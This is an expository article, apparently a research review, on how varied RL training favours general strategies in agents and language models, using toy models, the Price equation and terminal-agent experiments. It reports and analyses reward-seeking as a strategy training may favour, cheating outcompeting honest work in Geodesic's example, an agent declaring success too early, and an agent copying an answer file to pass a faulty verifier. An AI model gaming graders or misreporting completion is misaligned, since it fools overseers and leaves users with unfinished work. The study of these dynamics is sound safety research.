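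*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to XLand's variety. It generates two-dimensional physics puzzles from shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. After 5 billion steps of training on random puzzles, agents solved most of the small hand-designed levels on the first attempt, but fewer of the medium ones, and they improved only slowly on the large ones. The agents did not train on any of the 74 hand-designed levels, but the generator could in principle have produced all of them.

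The researchers also measured one behaviour directly by placing a machine containing the green shape below a blue target it could not reach and recording whether the agent moved the machine underneath the target. The agent did this very well with a car and a thruster-driven body, less well with a snake, and only to some extent across 2,000 randomly generated bodies. Steering towards a target therefore carried over to unfamiliar bodies. But training had given the agent a small reward for reducing the distance to the target, and approaching it was still the best policy in the test, so the result cannot show whether the agent approaches targets when it shouldn't.

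A level called Car-Ramp comes closer to testing that, because the car must first back away from the target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. The general agent solved it on about 5 per cent of first attempts, while agents that trained only on that level never reached the target in a billion steps. Further training reinforced the general agent's occasional successes, and it soon learned to solve the level reliably. Matthews and colleagues found only 2 levels out of 74 where general training succeeded and training on the level itself failed. They do not report how the general agent failed on its other first attempts at Car-Ramp, so we can't tell how often it drove straight at the target.

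## Why varied training should favour behaviours that work in many tasks

The Kinetix agent could sometimes solve Car-Ramp on its first attempt because a single network played every level, so it could use whatever it had learned on random puzzles. The XLand agent and AdA also used one network for all their tasks. Varied training of a shared network should favour general habits because it reinforces a behaviour in every task where that behaviour helps, so a widely useful behaviour is reinforced in more tasks than a trick that works in only one.

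Suppose a network trains equally often on 100 tasks. Looking around before acting adds 0.05 to its expected score in 80 of them. A trick that exploits a quirk of one task adds 0.5 there and nothing elsewhere. Over one round of the tasks, looking around adds 80 × 0.05 = 4 points and the trick adds 0.5. If reward in each of the 80 tasks strengthens the same tendency to look around, training favours looking around eight times as strongly as the trick.

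The trick need not disappear. A network that can recognise the trick's own task can keep using it there, where it is worth ten times as much as looking around. In an unfamiliar task, the trick does not apply, and only the general behaviour remains.

The argument rests on three assumptions:

- **The behaviour pays on average.** If looking around gains 0.05 in 60 tasks but loses 0.1 in the other 40, the total is 3 − 4 = −1, and training discourages it. A network that can tell the two groups of tasks apart may then learn to look around in only one of them.
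- **The network already does it sometimes.** Reward can strengthen only what the network tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes this point about motives as well as actions, arguing that exploration determines which of them the reward function ever gets to evaluate. AdA's failure at Spacer Tool may be a case of this.
- **Learning carries over.** An update in one task has to raise the behaviour in others. If the network learns "look around in kitchens" and "look around in warehouses" as unrelated routines, each gets reinforcement from only one source, and the general behaviour loses its advantage.

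AdA's better results with a larger pool of tasks fit the argument, but they concern scores and not habits.

### A race between general and local strategies

The essay *Physics of RL* (2026) turns the argument into a toy model. It focuses on *reward-seeking*, which means choosing actions based on predictions of what the grader will reward, rather than on what users or developers want. The same algebra applies to other general strategies, such as exploring or checking one's work. According to a footnote, much of the discussion would apply to any pattern of thought that leads to reward in enough of the training, such as seeking power as a means to other things.

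In each training environment i, the model either uses the general strategy or does not. Its expected reward is:

Rᵢ = pᵢ · gᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) · lᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance that the model uses the general strategy, gᵢ is its average reward when it does, and lᵢ is its average reward when it relies on what the essay calls *local skill*, meaning tactics that suit this environment and may not help in others. If pᵢ is 1 per cent, gᵢ is 0.8 and lᵢ is 0.2, the model's expected reward is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.206.

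Training changes all three quantities. The model tracks the log-odds of using the general strategy, zᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)), which can take any value while pᵢ stays between 0 and 1. Moving the log-odds in the direction that increases expected reward, and adding the effect of learning in other environments, gives this growth equation:

dzᵢ/dt = α · Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · (gⱼ − lⱼ)

The *learnability* α sets how fast the tendency changes. The *coupling* Cᵢⱼ is the share of an update in environment j that carries over to environment i, and equals 1 when i and j are the same. The *skill gap* gⱼ − lⱼ is how much better the general strategy does. The factor pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) makes a rare strategy slow to spread. This factor is about 0.01 when the chance pⱼ is 1 per cent and 0.25 when it is 50 per cent, so the same skill gap produces about 25 times less growth at 1 per cent.

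The payoffs follow similar equations with their own learnabilities and couplings. Local skills improve in proportion to 1 − p, because the model practises them only when it is not using the general strategy, and the general strategy improves in proportion to p. Both can eventually reach a perfect score, so a general strategy that starts out better but rarely used has to spread before the local skills catch up.

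In a single environment, the general strategy can win if it starts with a higher payoff and local skill improves slowly. It can also win without an initial advantage if it improves fast enough with practice to soon overtake local skill.

Adding environments can let the general strategy win. Suppose there are N similar environments and each pair has the same coupling c. The general strategy's growth rate is then multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)c. With 100 environments and a coupling of 0.5, it grows 50.5 times as fast as it would in one environment. If local skills don't transfer, they improve no faster than before. The smallest number of environments at which the general strategy wins is called the *critical diversity*.

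### A worked example of critical diversity

A simplified case shows how large that number might be. Let the general strategy transfer fully between environments (c = 1) and local skills not at all, and set the learnabilities to 1. Hold the general strategy's payoff at 0.8, and let the local payoff start at 0.2. Count the general strategy as winning if the model uses it more than half the time before local skill catches up. Solving the equations gives:

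N > [ 1/p₀ + ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) − 2 ] / 3.91

Here p₀ is the initial chance of using the general strategy. The number 3.91 comes from adding up the skill gap as the local payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Initial chance of the general strategy | Critical diversity |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 environments |
| 1% | 27 environments |
| 0.1% | 257 environments |

If the strategy is ten times rarer at the start, it needs roughly ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* finds the same pattern in its calculations, where the boundary is nearly straight when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

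Near the boundary, a small change in the number of environments can determine whether the general strategy prevails, because each increase in its use makes the next one faster. If its initial chance of being used is 1 per cent, that chance rises to only 1.6 per cent with 10 environments before local skill catches up. It reaches 41 per cent with 26 environments and passes 99 per cent with 28. In the full model, the general strategy also improves with practice, which would lower the critical numbers of environments and help it stay ahead of local skill.

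These numbers depend heavily on the assumption about transfer. If local skills transferred as well as the general strategy does in this example, extra environments would speed up both equally, and variety would not affect which one prevailed. The prediction therefore depends on how much better the general strategy transfers, and we cannot work that out from the number of tasks in a training set.

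*Physics of RL* also simulates environments that differ from one another. Each environment is a point in a space of 4 or 100 dimensions, and the coupling between two environments weakens with distance. Initial payoffs and learnabilities vary at random. Across sets of up to 10,000 environments, the general strategy again became more common as diversity grew, provided that it had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills. The paper rescales the distances in each kind of space to keep the critical diversity within a manageable range, so the simulations support the trend but not any particular number of environments.

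### What the toy model leaves out

*Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as strong and unrealistic. It assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, although a model may think briefly about its grader and then do the task. It also assumes that effects from different environments add up, and that getting better at the task in the ordinary way does not help the model when it reasons about reward. Yet a programmer who can guess what the tests check still has to write working code. In a footnote, the paper suggests letting skill at the task improve the reward-seeking route too, which would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

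In the discussion below the essay, a commenter asked whether "general" was the right way to separate reward-seeking from local skill. Arithmetic also generalises well, and it is not reward-seeking. This seriously limits what we can learn about motives from the model. Training on thousands of tasks should favour arithmetic, careful reading and testing one's work for the same reason that it should favour thinking about the grader. Which behaviour grows most depends on how much reward each one earns and how often it occurs at the start of training. A large number of tasks does not by itself favour the worrying behaviour, thinking about the grader, over the others.

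The same commenter wanted the model to include a penalty, and thought that it could either favour or discourage reward-seeking. If learning a separate skill for every environment is heavily penalised, a single strategy that replaces them all has an advantage. But if reward-seeking only works on top of local skill, the network would be penalised for both and might do better to improve the local skill. For example, if reasoning about the grader raised the average score by 0.02 but a penalty for long answers lowered it by 0.03, training would discourage that reasoning however many environments there were. The essay explicitly sets such penalties aside.

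Another commenter praised the idea of learnability but doubted that it always favours the general strategy, because a drive tied to a particular context may make the best tactics there easier to discover. For example, a model with a drive to write tidy code might find the cleanest solution sooner than one that first tries to infer what the grader will reward.

The author thinks checking the assumptions one by one in existing training runs would be hopelessly difficult, and proposes building small test cases instead. Researchers would fine-tune a language model to reason about reward often enough for training to reinforce it in environments where it helps. They would then train copies on one environment at a time and measure how far the reasoning and the skills spread to the other environments. Finally, they would train on larger sets of environments to test the central claim directly, which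 is that a larger set should let reward-seeking take over from a lower starting rate.

### Useless traits that rise with useful ones

The toy model concerns strategies that earn reward, but training can also reinforce a behaviour that earns none, if it tends to occur in the same outputs as one that does. The same effect occurs in selective breeding. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

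Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the mathematics of such breeding to language models. A *trait* is any measurable tendency of a model, such as checking its work or agreeing with the user. When training changes how common a trait is without the reward targeting it, they call this *trait hitchhiking*. The change in the trait's average level T over one training step is:

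ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

Here s is the amount of the trait in an output. The weight ω is the output's probability after the step divided by its probability before, so it is above 1 for outputs that become more common. The covariance is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The last term covers changes in s for an unchanged output. It is zero for any trait researchers can read from the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model produced it. Biologists know the formula as the Price equation, after George Price, who published it in 1970.

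Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions and sometimes restates the question first. Restating doesn't affect whether the answer is right, and the reward depends only on the answer. But answers that restate the question are right more often, perhaps because restating questions and answering them correctly were common in the same textbooks. One training step makes every correct answer 1.2 times as likely and every wrong one 0.8 times as likely.

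| Type of answer | Share before | Weight ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, restates the question | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Correct, does not restate it | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Wrong, restates the question | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Wrong, does not restate it | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

Restating rises from 40 to 44 per cent. In the equation, the average of ω · s is 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44, the average weight is 1 and the average of s is 0.40, so the covariance is 0.44 − 1 × 0.40 = 0.04, which matches the rise of 4 percentage points. If training continued in this way until every answer was correct, restating would level off at 60 per cent, its share among correct answers. The pointless spin in the fetching example had zero covariance because it was equally common in good and bad runs.

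A trait that appears in every task after varied training may therefore never have helped with any of them. Variety should make some of these accidental traits less common. If restating accompanies correct answers in arithmetic but wrong answers in chemistry, training on arithmetic strengthens the habit and training on chemistry weakens it. Variety doesn't help when a trait accompanies success in nearly every task without contributing to it.

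### Testing the Price equation on language models

Soubki and colleagues began with an artificial policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. A hidden quality score determined the chance of reward. They also gave some actions a trait that had no effect on reward, and made it more common, less common or equally common among high-quality actions. Over 2,000 training steps, the policy came to choose actions with the trait more often when high-quality actions were more likely to have it, and less often when they were less likely to have it, although the reward rule was the same throughout.

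They then trained a language model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, or hint, which was correct in 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of training questions, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight attempts at each question. To measure deference to the hint, they used 512 test questions with two different wrong hints each, and checked how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when it was the hint.

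| Share of training hints that were correct | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints, 10% or 25% | None |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

This deference itself helped the model earn reward. The example question has four options, so copying a hint that is right half the time does twice as well as guessing, and a model that is still poor at arithmetic gains reward by copying. Copying hints that are right a quarter of the time is no better than guessing, and the habit never developed at that rate.

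A model that follows a wrong hint at test time always gets the answer wrong, so this test is similar to the door that loses points. The models still copied the hints. The network could learn the arithmetic, since models trained without hints got 99 per cent of the test questions right when no hint was shown. But a model that copied hints throughout training may never have learned to do the sums, and so may have had no better alternative. Testing the hint-followers on questions without hints would help show whether they can do the sums but copy out of habit, or never learned to do them.

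In another experiment, the researchers trained a model with about two billion weights on word problems and tracked 15 of its internal features. They found the features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features. Before training, five were associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers and five with neither. During training, the first group generally became more active and the second less active, and both levelled off after three to five of the 20 updates. The neutral features stayed near their starting levels overall. Accuracy kept improving after the first two groups levelled off, so their association with success had probably weakened.

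The Price equation's estimates of the change at each step had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed changes in the features, and in the hint experiment the estimated and observed final averages differed by less than 0.016. This close match is weak evidence for the theory, because the equation is true by definition and computing ω requires the updated model. The match shows that the researchers can estimate the terms accurately from a sample of outputs. The initial correlations are more useful for prediction, because the researchers measured them before training and they generally indicated which way a feature would move.

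Soubki and colleagues state this limit, calling the equation an accounting mechanism and not a forecast. The equation also doesn't explain transfer. If researchers measure a trait on coding questions while the model trains on arithmetic, ω already includes whatever carried over from arithmetic to coding. The toy model treats this coupling as a separate quantity, but its value has to be assumed.

Researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research describe a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues. It is meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can act on the pressure responsible instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards. Van der Weij and colleagues report checking the framework on several training pipelines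 and models. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

The condition about computing matters because a model trained on ten times as many tasks usually gets more training as well. In the simplified race above, dividing a fixed budget among more environments slows each local skill, since the model practises it less often, but doesn't slow the general strategy, which the model practises in every environment. The skill gap therefore lasts longer, giving the general strategy more time to spread. A fair experiment would give two copies of a model the same number of updates, one on 10 environments and the other on 1,000, and compare their behaviour on tasks new to both.

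### Why the starting point matters

Reward often cannot distinguish between two ways of succeeding. The alignment research group Geodesic uses a small model of its own to show what happens then. A policy chooses among a few actions, and training changes the score behind each action k in proportion to:

πₖ · (rₖ − r̄)

Here πₖ is the action's current probability, rₖ is its reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. Suppose that actions A and B both earn 1 and a third action earns 0, with probabilities of 20, 10 and 70 per cent. The average reward is 0.3, so A's score grows by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 units and B's by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Although A and B earn the same reward, A's lead over B grows because the policy tries A more often. Geodesic proves that the ratio of A's probability to B's keeps growing in the idealised version of this training. In simulations with random sampling, even when A and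 B start with equal probabilities, a few lucky early attempts can decide which one takes over. Something similar could explain why the model learned to follow hints that were 90 per cent accurate in only two of the three runs.

Unequal rewards can change which behaviour training favours. In Geodesic's example, honest work on a task earns 0.8 on average, because the model can't solve everything, while a cheat always earns 1. Suppose the model works honestly 20 per cent of the time, cheats 1 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. Its average reward is 0.17. Multiplying each behaviour's frequency by how far its reward exceeds that average gives a gain of 0.126 for honest work (0.2 × 0.63) and 0.008 for cheating (0.01 × 0.83). Once the model works honestly 98 per cent of the time and cheats the other 2 per cent, its average reward is 0.804. Honest work now earns slightly less than average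 and becomes less frequent, while cheating becomes more frequent. A good starting point delays the cheating, but in this example enough further training always leads to it.

Geodesic applies the same reasoning to motives. In its simulations, two patterns of thought lead to identical actions in training, and one of them leads to failure in a new setting. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two looked exactly alike during training, but only the run in which the good pattern was more common at the start behaved well in the new setting. Geodesic offers the simulations as aids to intuition, not as evidence about real language models, and they cover only one task.

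### Context-bound habits or reasoning about reward?

These models bear on a long-running dispute about what reward does to an agent. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the source of the trash-collecting agent, argues that if an agent never thinks about reward while getting it, training can't strengthen such thoughts. This view suggests that an agent learns many routines, each triggered by the kind of situation in which it was once rewarded.

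*Physics of RL* accepts much of this. A model can earn high reward without representing reward, and in the extreme case it could memorise a table of good actions for every training environment. But the essay also points to cases in which models began reasoning about reward during training without being told to. It defines a reward-seeker as a model that "habitually reasons about wanting to achieve reward" in many environments and acts on that reasoning. By this definition, thinking about the grader can itself be a habit, even though it produces a new plan for each task.

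Much of the disagreement comes down to the size of p₀. If p₀ is zero, meaning the network never tries a strategy, the formula for critical diversity requires infinitely many environments, which is Turner's point in another form. The game-world agents had no concept of a grader, but a language model has been trained on text about exams and about its own kind of training, so its chance of considering the grader starts above zero. Whether a realistic variety of environments is then enough depends on the skill gap and the coupling.

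Coupling may be weaker than in the toy model. Puria (2026) observes in *Puria's Shortform* that models adjust their behaviour strongly to whoever they believe is judging them. This may be why the habit of following automatic graders to the letter has not fully spread to work that people judge. A model could reason explicitly about reward in every graded task and hardly ever elsewhere. Puria also warns that removing a model's general knowledge about graders might backfire, because a model that can no longer tell graded work from ordinary work might be equally literal-minded in both. There is a case for removing specific knowledge of the test environments, since it makes score-seeking easier.

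Another difficulty, raised in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, is that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training could favour. According to the essay, there is no special reason to expect it over the others. One model might want high reward for the current episode, while another might want the return that training credits to its individual actions. The two models would behave alike through most of training.

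Whether a model alters its score is also a poor guide to whether it is planning. A commenter on *Physics of RL* distinguished between an agent looking ahead and an agent treating the grading process as something it can change. An agent might stumble on a way to alter its score, receive a high reward and do it more often, without ever looking ahead.

A more telling experiment would keep the task the same and change what the model believes about its grader. A coding model that reasons about reward should start writing shorter functions as soon as it learns that a new grader prefers them, even if it has never been rewarded for doing so, while a model that acts from habit should carry on as before. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated a published test of this kind on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

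Testing models on unfamiliar scoring rules would help too. A model that works out what earns reward should handle a strange but clearly described rule on its first attempt, while a model with a set of local routines should fall back on the one it learned for the most similar task. If the rule is described only in a file that the model has no other reason to open, opening that file would be further evidence that the model reasons about reward, unless it opens every file by habit.

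Written reasoning should be interpreted more cautiously. A model may mention its grader more often as training proceeds because the mentions contribute to success, or because they accompany careful work that would have succeeded anyway. The Price equation gives the same rise in both cases. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could delete the mentions partway through an answer, let the model continue, and compare its actions and score with those from unedited attempts.

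## Working habits that transfer in language-model agents

In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) came close to the fair experiment on variety outlined above, using a language model and different numbers of task types. Their agents work in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer and reading the results. A task might be to repair a web server or extract figures from log files. When the agent signals that it has finished, a program called a *verifier* tests the result. The agent receives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

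The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, and taught it to imitate recorded terminal sessions. They then ran reinforcement learning on tasks from two, four, six or all eight domains, and tested each version on about 300 held-out tasks from all eight.

| Domain of the test tasks | Solved before reinforcement learning | After training on two domains | After training on all eight |
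|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging (one of the two) | 43.5% | 52.2% | 54.3% |
| Systems (one of the two) | 26.2% | 46.4% | 52.4% |
| Build | 34.4% | 45.9% | 42.6% |
| Data | 29.2% | 47.7% | 56.9% |
| Graph | 28.1% | 53.1% | 68.8% |
| Numerical | 45.5% | 57.6% | 69.7% |
| Security | 21.9% | 46.9% | 40.6% |
| Text | 44.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| All | 32.3% | 49.2% | 53.9% |

Training on debugging and systems tasks alone produced nearly four fifths of the improvement from training on all eight domains, and training on four domains matched training on eight. On a simple average, the six untrained domains gained about 17 points and the two trained ones about 14, so little of what the agent learned can have been specific to debugging or systems work. The results for individual domains are less reliable. The figures for text tasks, for example, would fit a change from four successes to five in nine tasks,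 and even the overall rates have a sampling error of almost 3 points.

The eight domains are also more alike than their names suggest. All the tasks came from one synthetic collection and used the same terminal, basic commands and way of declaring the work finished. On the scale of five grades of "unseen", most of these tests were new games built from familiar parts. An agent could have improved in every domain just by learning to finish before it ran out of turns. However, an agent trained on all the domains, with one addition to the reward, also improved on tasks written by other groups. Its average score on four outside benchmarks rose from 12.5 to 19.4 out of 100.

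### Skills and behaviours

Yao and colleagues explain the transfer by distinguishing skills from behaviours. A *skill* is the ability to get a single step right, such as writing a search command or installing a package. A *behaviour* is a pattern across steps, such as looking at the files before changing them, checking the result before finishing, or dropping an approach that keeps failing. They hypothesise that the model gets its skills mostly from imitation and from pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text, and that reinforcement learning then mainly changes the behaviours that determine when it uses those skills. A better behaviour can help on any task for which the model already has the skills, so practice at debugging could improve numerical work.

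Consistent with this, the counts of the six behaviours they tracked had shifted after training on the two domains, in the untrained domains as well as the trained ones.

The agent's skills changed less. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, labelled which of 60 skills appeared in the agent's attempts at 589 benchmark tasks, before and after reinforcement learning. Rare skills stayed rare, and skills that had appeared together mostly still did (a correlation of 0.83). The pattern of which tasks used similar sets of skills changed far more (a correlation of 0.27). Some of that change is probably noise, because a language model samples its words at random and would not approach every task the same way twice even without further training.

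The researchers also compared how well skills and behaviours predict success. They fitted one simple statistical model to the skills and task categories in each attempt, and another to 12 behaviours that a program measured by fixed rules. They scored each model by its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing gives 0.5. The behaviour model's AUC was 0.64 before reinforcement learning and 0.74 after it, while the skill model's stayed near 0.55.

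The AUC does not show whether the behaviour produced the success. An agent stuck on a hard task repeats its commands because it is stuck, and the repetition then predicts failure without causing it. Checking before finishing is the best single predictor, but part of its AUC of 0.63 may come from how attempts are scored. An attempt gets credit for a check only if the agent declares that it has finished, and any attempt that reaches the limit of 64 turns or ten minutes counts as a failure. An attempt that never finishes therefore gets no credit for checking and also fails, so checking would correlate with success even if no check ever caught a mistake.

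The skill labels record whether an attempt included, say, a search command, but not whether it was the right one, so skill could matter a great deal even though the predictor based on these labels is near chance.

### Paying an agent to check its work

Yao and colleagues then ran an experiment that gets closer to cause and effect, by rewarding checks directly. Their training algorithm makes eight attempts at each task and gives every step a credit:

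A = (r − r̄) / σ + s

Here r is 1 if the attempt passed and 0 if it failed, r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of r over the eight attempts, and s is a small bonus or penalty for that step. Without the bonus, training makes checking more common only when it appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. If all eight attempts fail, every r equals the average, so the first term is zero and the agent learns nothing from the outcome. With the bonus, each check still earns s, so checking becomes more common even though it led to no successes.

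The bonus made the agent check more often before finishing, but its average score on the four benchmarks was no better than with the ordinary reward. The researchers conclude that checking is correlated with success but does not directly cause it. A penalty for looping reduced repetition and raised the score, so they kept it as the only addition in the version that reached 19.4.

The safer conclusion is only that the extra checks brought no overall benefit, since the agent may well have needed the checks it was already making. The rule for identifying a check is also crude. It counts any read-only command among the last three before the agent finishes, so an agent can satisfy it by listing a folder and ignoring the output.

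Even so, the result shows that training can push a behaviour beyond the point where it is useful. How much an agent learns to check its work depends on what training rewards, even if the extra checks catch too few mistakes to be useful. The same problem could arise wherever developers reward signs of good work alongside the work itself.

The bonus made certain commands more probable near the end of a task, but this does not show that the model values checking. A pure habit would produce the same rise, and so would a planner that wrongly expected the checks to improve its chances. These checks are like the useless door in the fetching example, and similar tests would help distinguish the explanations. Researchers could steadily increase the penalty for each check, or disable the usual read-only commands and see whether the agent finds another way to inspect its work.

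Because the researchers added the bonus deliberately, the experiment also shows little about how much useless checking a model would learn from an outcome reward alone. Under that kind of reward, checks can become more common only if they contribute to success or happen to occur alongside it.

### A habit of stopping early

An earlier run by the same group seems to have produced a harmful habit. That run used different training environments and gave partial credit. Half the reward depended on the share of tests passed, and the other half was a bonus for passing them all. An agent that passes six of ten tests and stops receives a reward of 0.3, but it would score zero on three of the four outside benchmarks.

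The agent in this run was first trained by imitation on data that covered a narrow range of skills. During reinforcement learning, its scores rose on both the training tasks and new tasks of the same kind but fell on the outside benchmarks, and its outputs grew shorter. Yao and colleagues examined its attempts and concluded that it had mainly learned to declare success too early.

This is their clearest case of a working habit that earned reward in training and lowered performance elsewhere. It does not prove a habit in the strict sense, because a planner that expected partial credit on the benchmarks would have stopped early too. The starting point also mattered, since under the same reward an agent that had already imitated a wider range of skills improved on the outside benchmarks. The researchers suggest that this agent could solve the training tasks and so had less to gain from shortcuts.

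Faulty verifiers can spoil a good habit in a similar way. GPT-5.4 audited the collection of environments behind the main experiments and flagged more than 60 per cent of them, most often because the verifier would accept work that did not solve the task. The researchers removed the flagged environments before training. In one of them, an agent had to read a news ticker from a video. It looked through the files, found one that contained the correct text, and then tried to read the video. When its own reading matched the text poorly, it copied the answer from the file and earned full reward. Looking through the files before acting is usually sensible, but here the reward also reinforced using whatever the agent found.

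### When the interface changes too

Transfer is much weaker when the agent has to learn new commands and read a new kind of display. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), a search engine for answering questions (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The agents were versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with three and seven billion weights.

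| Model | Average gain in the training environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Three billion weights | 50.7 points | 3.3 points |
| Seven billion weights | 41.5 points | 3.4 points |

 

Some effects were large even though the averages were small. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, whereas the agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details. This working habit carried over to a new environment where it was still useful. An agent trained in ALFWorld lacked this habit when tested on SearchQA, and in the example Xi and colleagues describe, it issued nearly the same search again and again.

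BabyAI training had the opposite effect on the larger model, lowering its WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. Unlike WebShop, BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. The researchers found that the agent had come to depend on the list and failed to produce valid actions without it. Similarly, the rat's lever-pressing weakens in a different box because a cue it depends on is missing. But dependence on the list cannot be the whole explanation, since the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36.

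The terminal agents had an easier task than agents that move to a new interface. Their domains changed, but their commands and the form of the results did not, so situations that required checking looked much the same in each domain. In a new interface, an agent has to recognise those situations from different signs and then work out how to check.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for training environments that make such transfer less fragile. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in one of four environments and tested it in the others, where performance usually fell. Training in WebShop, for example, lowered success in ALFWorld from 25.8 to 10.8 per cent. Performance tended to fall less after training in environments that gave the agent more text and required longer plans. Realism mattered less. Training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle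 about pushing a box, preserved other abilities better than training in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The researchers call this evidence indicative because they used only four environments.

They tested the first property by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall was painted blue, to what the agent saw in about half of its training attempts. After Sokoban training, agents trained with the added text succeeded in 24.8 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 15.0 per cent for those trained without it. The model had scored 34.4 per cent before Sokoban training, so the added text reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. The text may help by making the agent pick out what matters, so that its routines depend less on one environment's wording.

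Letting the model reason step by step during training also helped preserve its performance elsewhere. Imitation training beforehand protected performance in the environments it covered, but made later losses more likely in Sokoban, which it did not cover.

### Learning to explore in text games

Language models, like the XLand agent and AdA, can learn to explore from varied tasks. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed ten groups of text tasks that require gathering information, including twenty questions, Battleship and a murder mystery. In the bandit group, the agent has 20 tries on a set of slot machines and must then name the one that pays best. Training only on other groups raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on the bandit group from 42.25 to 62.25 per cent. Performance also improved on other held-out groups, though hardly at all on Mastermind.

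This is good evidence that practice at gathering information helps in a new kind of task. Tajwar and colleagues use "curious" only to mean that the agent gathers the information it needs to solve the task and no more. Their training discouraged needless exploration. For most tasks, they sampled 20 attempts and trained the model to prefer the one that succeeded in the fewest turns over a worse one. They trained on a fixed set of recorded attempts, which takes less computation than the continuing trial and error used to train the game-world agents.

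The closest counterpart to AdA is an agent that plays ten related games in a row, with its weights fixed and the earlier games still in its context. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) includes seven sets of such games. In one, the agent guesses a number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. Binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess, is a sensible method. But the targets in a sequence might all come from a hidden set of two or three numbers, and an agent that notices this can try those first.

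Three commercial models, all since superseded, often restarted the binary search with each new game. In a version with a wider range of numbers, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the previous nine targets had all fallen between 1,461 and 2,278, then opened with 5,365 and took more than a dozen turns. It followed the routine even after writing down the evidence against it, which looks much like a habit. The habit's origin is unclear, because binary search is a textbook method that would have appeared in the model's pretraining data.

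Mittal and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on whole sequences, so that a discovery in an early game earned credit for the later games it improved. On average, it scored 39 per cent more over a sequence than a copy trained on single games. To find out why, they let one agent play the first few number-guessing games and another take over with the same history. Using the sequence-trained agent for the early games raised the later score by 0.7 to 17.4 per cent, while using it for the later games raised that score by 13 to 30 per cent. Training AdA on repeated trials likewise seemed mainly to improve its use of what it had found.

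Transfer to a new game was modest. Agents trained on three games scored an average of 14 per cent more than the untrained model on a fourth. In number guessing, their score still fell by 9 per cent from the first game to the last, while the untrained model's fell by 45 per cent. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from playing each game better, without learning much from one game to the next.

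In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained Llama 3.1 by reinforcement learning on Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the player must reach a goal without falling through the ice. With its weights fixed, the model then adapted in context to maps it had never seen, including some outside the training range, and to conditions that changed during play. Rentschler and Roberts call the findings a proof of concept, which seems right because the tests stayed within one game.

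### What pretraining supplies

The XLand agent's first generation began with random weights, but a language model begins reinforcement learning after training on many examples of people checking sums, interpreting error messages and following up clues. When it checks its work in a new domain, reinforcement learning may have taught it to do so or only made an existing behaviour more common.

*SIMA 2* (2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, describes an agent that plays video games through the screen, keyboard and mouse. It can carry out tasks in games it did not train on, such as the Viking survival game ASKA, and in photorealistic worlds that another model generates. The setting resembles XLand, but the team started from Gemini, Google's language model, and trained it to imitate gameplay, most of it recorded from people. If the agent explores sensibly in ASKA, it could have picked that up from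 the human players or from Gemini's pretraining. The results are therefore good evidence that competence transfers to new worlds, but weak evidence about habits learned through reward.

Separating the two sources requires knowing what text the model was trained on. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included worked solutions in distinct formats, some written as programs and others in ordinary English. When the researchers then rewarded correct answers to school mathematics problems, the models quickly began writing most of their solutions in one format.

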